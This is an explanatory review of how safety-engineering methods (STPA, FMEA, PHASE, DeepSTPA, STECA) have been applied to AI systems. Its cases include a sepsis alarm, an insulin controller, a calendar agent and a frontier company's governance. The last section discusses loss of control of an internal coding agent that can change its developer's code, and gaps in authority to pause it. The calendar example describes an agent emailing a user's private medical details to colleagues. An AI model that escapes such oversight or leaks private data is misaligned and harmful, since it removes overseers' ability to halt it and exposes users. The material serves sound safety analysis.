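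The filter in that study removed foreign-language captions, as intended, and the models did not generate images. Even so, the results show that a harmful filtering decision can raise scores on a popular test, and that a different test of the same models can reveal the harm.

Zhou and colleagues likewise found the dialect problem by testing models, and they largely fixed it in the model too, leaving the training data's filters unchanged. They retrained the part of Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, that processes the prompt. This raised the model's average score on dialect prompts from 62.5 to 86.0, slightly above its original score on standard American prompts.

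Still, the FMEA gave a reason to test unfamiliar English words, including dialect, two years before this benchmark appeared, and it identified a development step that could cause the harm. But Rismani and colleagues predicted the harm without observing it. They did not measure how many words a language filter had removed or show that a filter had prevented an artist from getting a picture. They acknowledge that such predictions are hard to validate because the failures have not yet happened.

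### The authors' limits and the inside of the model

Four of the six authors had carried out FMEA or STPA in training or in industry, but none had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The developers they interviewed supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. Rismani and colleagues expect that involving expert safety engineers and developers would improve the results. They also warn that one case does not support general conclusions, and that a false assumption about how the system fits together will lead to errors in the findings.

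The authors also name a company culture that favours fast launches as a possible source of bias in an analysis. Four of them worked at Google, which develops text-to-image models, and the lead author was a part-time intern there.

They did not analyse the inside of the model because they found it hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure. A research scientist in the earlier interviews had described the same difficulty with large models. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried to overcome it with an extension called DeepSTPA. They had surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two covered development as well as operation, and none analysed the inside of a component.

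DeepSTPA adds two sets of control loops to the control structure. One follows the model through data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and the other follows data through the layers of the neural network. Qi and colleagues demonstrated it on an automatic emergency brake whose controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward for good behaviour. Ordinary STPA identifies that the controller may fail to send the correct braking signal, and DeepSTPA adds possible causes. The developers might define the reward incompletely, so that the controller never learns one of its goals, or a layer that scans the camera image might use too large a window and lose detail.

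Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but their evidence is a table of their own ratings. They rate STPA's hazard identification as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, without counting hazards or asking outside experts. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower, costlier and more complex, which matters because practitioners already doubt that they have time for ordinary STPA.

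The method would probably not have helped much with the text-to-image demo. A developer chooses the size of a scanning window, so that setting fits naturally in a diagram of who controls what. But a model's association of "brinjal" with eggplants comes from training, and no developer sets it in a particular layer.

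## STPA applied to medical algorithms, AI agents and AI companies

After comparing STPA and FMEA on text-to-image software, Rismani continued with STPA alone. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024, since revised), Rismani and colleagues adapt STPA into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The guideline is based on three cases. In the Netherlands, a hospital is developing a model that estimates whether a very premature infant is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening illness that follows an infection, so that doctors can test for it sooner. In Canada, researchers are developing a controller for the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's glucose and injects insulin. The controller would learn each patient's doses by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The third case is the text-to-image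 analysis from 2023, so it adds no independent evidence. At the time of the analysis, the sepsis model ran in the background without clinicians acting on its output, and the insulin controller was still a research project that wasn't treating anyone.

### Changes to the four steps

In STPA's first step, Rismani and colleagues sort losses into three groups: safety-critical losses such as an infant's death, performance-related losses such as wasted time, and sociotechnical losses such as a loss of privacy. This is a modest change, because Leveson and Thomas already counted privacy and reputation among possible losses. The choice of boundary matters more. PHASE analysts draw it around a process, such as preparing the data or using the system on a ward, rather than around the model. Developers choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns from them.

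In the insulin case, the risks the analysts found depended on where they drew the system boundary. For the device in operation, they found 17 unsafe control actions, mostly ways of delivering too much or too little insulin, and none that directly concerned social or ethical risk. Yet the project has a social motive. Clinical trials often exclude people with several illnesses and people from minority groups, so standard doses may suit them badly. The analysts found this problem only when they examined the design stage, where developers might train the controller in simulations that leave out the same people.

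In the second step, the control structure has to allow for components that switch between controlling and being controlled. If physicians are free to ignore the sepsis warning, they sit at the top of the diagram and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use the warning system, it sits above them and the alarm is a control action. The software is the same in both cases, so a team can't tell which diagram is right by testing the model and has to know the hospital's policy.

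The search for unsafe control actions needed little change. Rismani and colleagues found three common sources of these actions: malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and poor communication between teams.

For the last step, Rismani and colleagues add a type of loss scenario in which a system's capabilities outgrow its safeguards. For example, a company might retrain a model, or its customers might put the model to new uses, without anyone updating the filters and procedures. They argue that traditional STPA rarely considers this because it deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed. Their insulin case gives this idea little support, because none of the seven loss scenarios they list for the device in operation involves a controller that changes as it learns. The scenarios they do list include a badly designed reward, a faulty glucose sensor and a damaged pump.

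### An accurate alarm and a harmed infant

The sepsis case is the paper's clearest example of a hazard that a review focused on the model could miss. Late-onset sepsis is hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and blood tests are of limited use until the illness is well advanced. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, but early antibiotics have harmful side effects.

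Suppose a hospital introduces the model on the ward after an auditor tests it on past patients and finds its accuracy acceptable. One unsafe control action is that the physician does not order a blood test for an infant who has sepsis. In one possible loss scenario, the model misses the sepsis, and the physician trusts the model so much that they are reassured when no alarm sounds. In another, the alarm sounds, but the physician misunderstands why and orders the wrong test. Either way, treatment comes too late and the infant may die.

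An example with invented numbers shows why the audit would not detect this. Suppose the model warns of 90 in every 100 sepsis cases, and attentive physicians would notice 6 of the other 10 on their own. If physicians stop watching for sepsis when there is no alarm, the number of cases that nobody catches in time rises from 4 to 10, even though the model's accuracy has not changed.

The control structure also helps to identify who is responsible. A misdiagnosis might start with a gap in the training data, a flaw in the model or a physician who does not understand the alert, and different people would have to fix each one. Several causes can also combine, for example when a physician trusts an imperfect model.

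Another hazard on the list comes from entries in hospital records that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a particular test. A model trained on these entries could score well on past patients by detecting the physician's suspicion, which would make an audit misleading. The model would be of little use on the ward, where it is meant to warn the physician before they suspect anything.

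However, Rismani and colleagues did not do the accuracy audit or observe a clinician misreading an alarm. Machine learning developers already know to look for data that give away the answer, and a trial with clinicians would reveal overtrust more directly than a diagram would. The sepsis case is a good argument against relying on accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that a hospital needs STPA to see the danger.

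### Boundaries for general-purpose models

Some practitioners in the earlier interviews doubted that STPA could work for a model without a fixed use. Rismani and colleagues address this objection by narrowing the boundary of the analysis. For a text-to-image platform, they analyse the creation and sharing of one kind of output, such as a storyboard for a video. If the hazard is the spread of false or harmful content, the people inside this boundary can change the prompt, adjust the filters or decide not to publish. A boundary such as "use of the demo" would be too vague for analysts to tell whether anybody inside it could control a given hazard.

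The analysis then covers one use at a time. A company with a general-purpose chatbot would have to choose which uses to examine, and it would miss those it failed to anticipate. But it could examine processes that all the uses share, such as filtering the training data, just once.

PHASE analyses are also meant to be small. The guideline recommends no more than ten losses and suggests starting with two to six hazards, far fewer than in the hiking chatbot analysis. A short list is easier to discuss, though a team may settle on it too early. The guideline does not cover how to turn the results into detailed safety requirements.

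Rismani and colleagues piloted an early version of PHASE with students on a graduate course about the ethics of intelligent systems, and presented it at workshops. They used the feedback to refine the guideline and say that the pilot helped validate it. But they do not report how many students took part or which hazards the students found, so readers cannot tell from the pilot whether PHASE helps newcomers find more hazards than they would by brainstorming.

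They acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. They also note that a diagram of control and feedback poorly represents people who decide things together or influence each other informally.

### A risk score for prescription drugs

Before PHASE existed, an overlapping group that included Rismani had tried STPA on a medical algorithm. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) examines the scores that many US states use to flag patients who may misuse prescription drugs. Doctors and pharmacists consult the score before they prescribe or dispense certain medicines. Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert worked for two weeks from manuals and published research, without access to a real scoring system.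 They sorted about 30 losses into five groups and identified 13 unsafe control actions in two of the seven control loops they had drawn. The hazards include scores that are too high or too low, leaked scores, and doctors who abandon patients.

Their main finding is that states adopted the scores largely to prevent overdoses, but the model's target is drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. A patient with a high score may lose access to treatment and turn to illegal drugs, which are more dangerous. A reviewer who checked only how well the score predicted diversion could therefore approve a system that made patients less safe. Jatho and colleagues point out that as the programmes spread, diversion fell but overdose deaths rose. This is compatible with their scenario, but the rise could have had other causes.

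In a longer paper, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already found the mismatch, but argue that STPA revealed it in the first steps of the analysis, whereas the earlier work had taken substantial effort. This comparison is a little unfair, since the team had read research on these scores beforehand. The paper also cites a finding that an ordinary test of the model is enough to discover: in Angela Kilby's reconstruction of such a score, only 11% of the patients in the highest-scoring 1% were true positives.

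The 2023 paper adds a second case, police use of facial recognition, with 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. In one of these actions, the developers define success without considering social and ethical effects. Investigators may then trust a match too much, and a court may issue a warrant for the wrong person. The corresponding requirement would be to set suitable measures of success before building the model. Jatho and colleagues want each requirement to trace to a loss and to specify what needs better control, leaving developers free to choose how. Developers would still have to write most of the requirements themselves, although Jatho and colleagues describe their tables of unsafe control actions as a ready-made list of requirements.

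Jatho and colleagues also had to alter one of STPA's four categories. A decision about which data to include has no meaningful duration, so they replaced "too long or too short" with "too much or too little".

### From hazards to rules for an AI agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on requirements for AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, for instance by searching files or sending messages. It describes an attempt to turn the results of a hazard analysis into rules that software can enforce. Two of the researchers had worked on the hiking chatbot analysis.

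Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. It can list and change events and send emails. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting, and agrees to let the agent move the meeting. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and includes the reason, which it took from the calendar. The harm comes from combining the calendar and email tools, even though every tool works properly and no attacker is involved.

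Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so another loss is a late update. From these they derive two requirements, then rewrite each as a rule precise enough for software to check:

| Requirement | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|
| Emails contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to people who are not attending, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
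| The agent promptly tells everyone attending about a change | One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event |

The privacy rule restricts where data can flow, and the notification rule restricts the sequence of tool calls. Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing such rules with software outside the agent, which would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and refer uncertain cases to the user. The software would check every tool call before it took effect, so safety would not depend on the language model's judgement. The user would also see fewer requests for confirmation, which people tend to approve without reading when there are too many.

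The software can apply the privacy rule only if private data are labelled as private. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that tools must supply labels for confidentiality, trustworthiness and what the tool can do. If a tool labelled the medical appointment as public, the software would not block the email.

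They tested the idea on a simplified formal model of the agent and its tools, written in a logical language called Alloy. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set limit. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. The agent could still move a meeting and notify the participants under the rules.

This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and can prevent the leak within the model. But Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement software or tried it with real tools. They also left for later work whether developers can keep the labels accurate and whether users will tolerate the confirmations.

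The study also did not test whether STPA can discover hazards, since the leak was the example that motivated the work. Its process goes from losses to harmful behaviours to requirements without a control structure diagram, so it mainly uses STPA's first step. Testing the language model for privacy might well have revealed the same leak. The rule's advantage is that it would block the leak every time, whereas a test can only estimate how often the leak happens.

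Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that can do almost anything. Rismani and colleagues narrowed the boundary of their analysis of the text-to-image platform for much the same reason.

### An AI company reconstructed from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examine the company that develops the model rather than a single product. Their example is a generic frontier AI company that uses an AI coding agent internally, and the agent can change the company's own code. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm.

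They reconstructed the company from public material, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and legislation in California and the EU. They then applied STPA, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) and STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis). FRAM is used to study how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. STECA, which produced the findings about governance, is a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a description. Analysts using it check whether the description gives every controller the responsibilities, authority and feedback it needs.

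The analysis produced about 50 points on which the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. Four duties had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

Carlucci and colleagues consider the risk assessments and summaries especially important because they correspond to legal obligations, so outsiders should be able to verify who carries them out.

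They also found an imbalance in who may change the scale of deployment. A senior safety officer can widen deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but the documents do not identify anyone with the authority to narrow it. This overlaps with the missing owner for pausing and restricting a model, so the two may partly be the same gap.

The STPA part of the study shows why the gap could matter. One of its eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities. The resulting safety constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Somebody needs the authority to impose that restriction. In one unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent too late, for example because the company's decision procedure is slow.

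This hazard closely resembles the scenario that Rismani and colleagues added to STPA for AI, in which capabilities outgrow safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues report that they found the hazard using standard STPA. The added scenario may still be a useful reminder for analysts, but standard STPA can evidently identify the problem without it.

Carlucci and colleagues considered FMEA but decided against it because they judged it less suited to risks that arise from how components interact. They did not run an FMEA to compare. Their objection is reasonable for hazards that build up across several teams, but weaker for the governance gaps. An FMEA team that listed "restrict deployment" as a function could have written "nobody has the authority" as a failure mode, although scoring it would have been harder. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank even their own hazards, because they had no data on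 how often such problems occur and did not want to imply false precision.

Carlucci and colleagues did not check the findings against a company's internal data. An owner missing from the public documents may exist inside the company, and they do not claim otherwise. The generic company is also a composite, so a gap in it may not apply to every real developer. They add that other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different control structure from the same documents.

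Their results are therefore most useful as questions for developers and regulators. Testing a model would not answer these questions, but a company could answer the one about narrowing deployment by publishing who has the authority to do it. A careful reader of the safety frameworks might have asked some of the questions without STECA.
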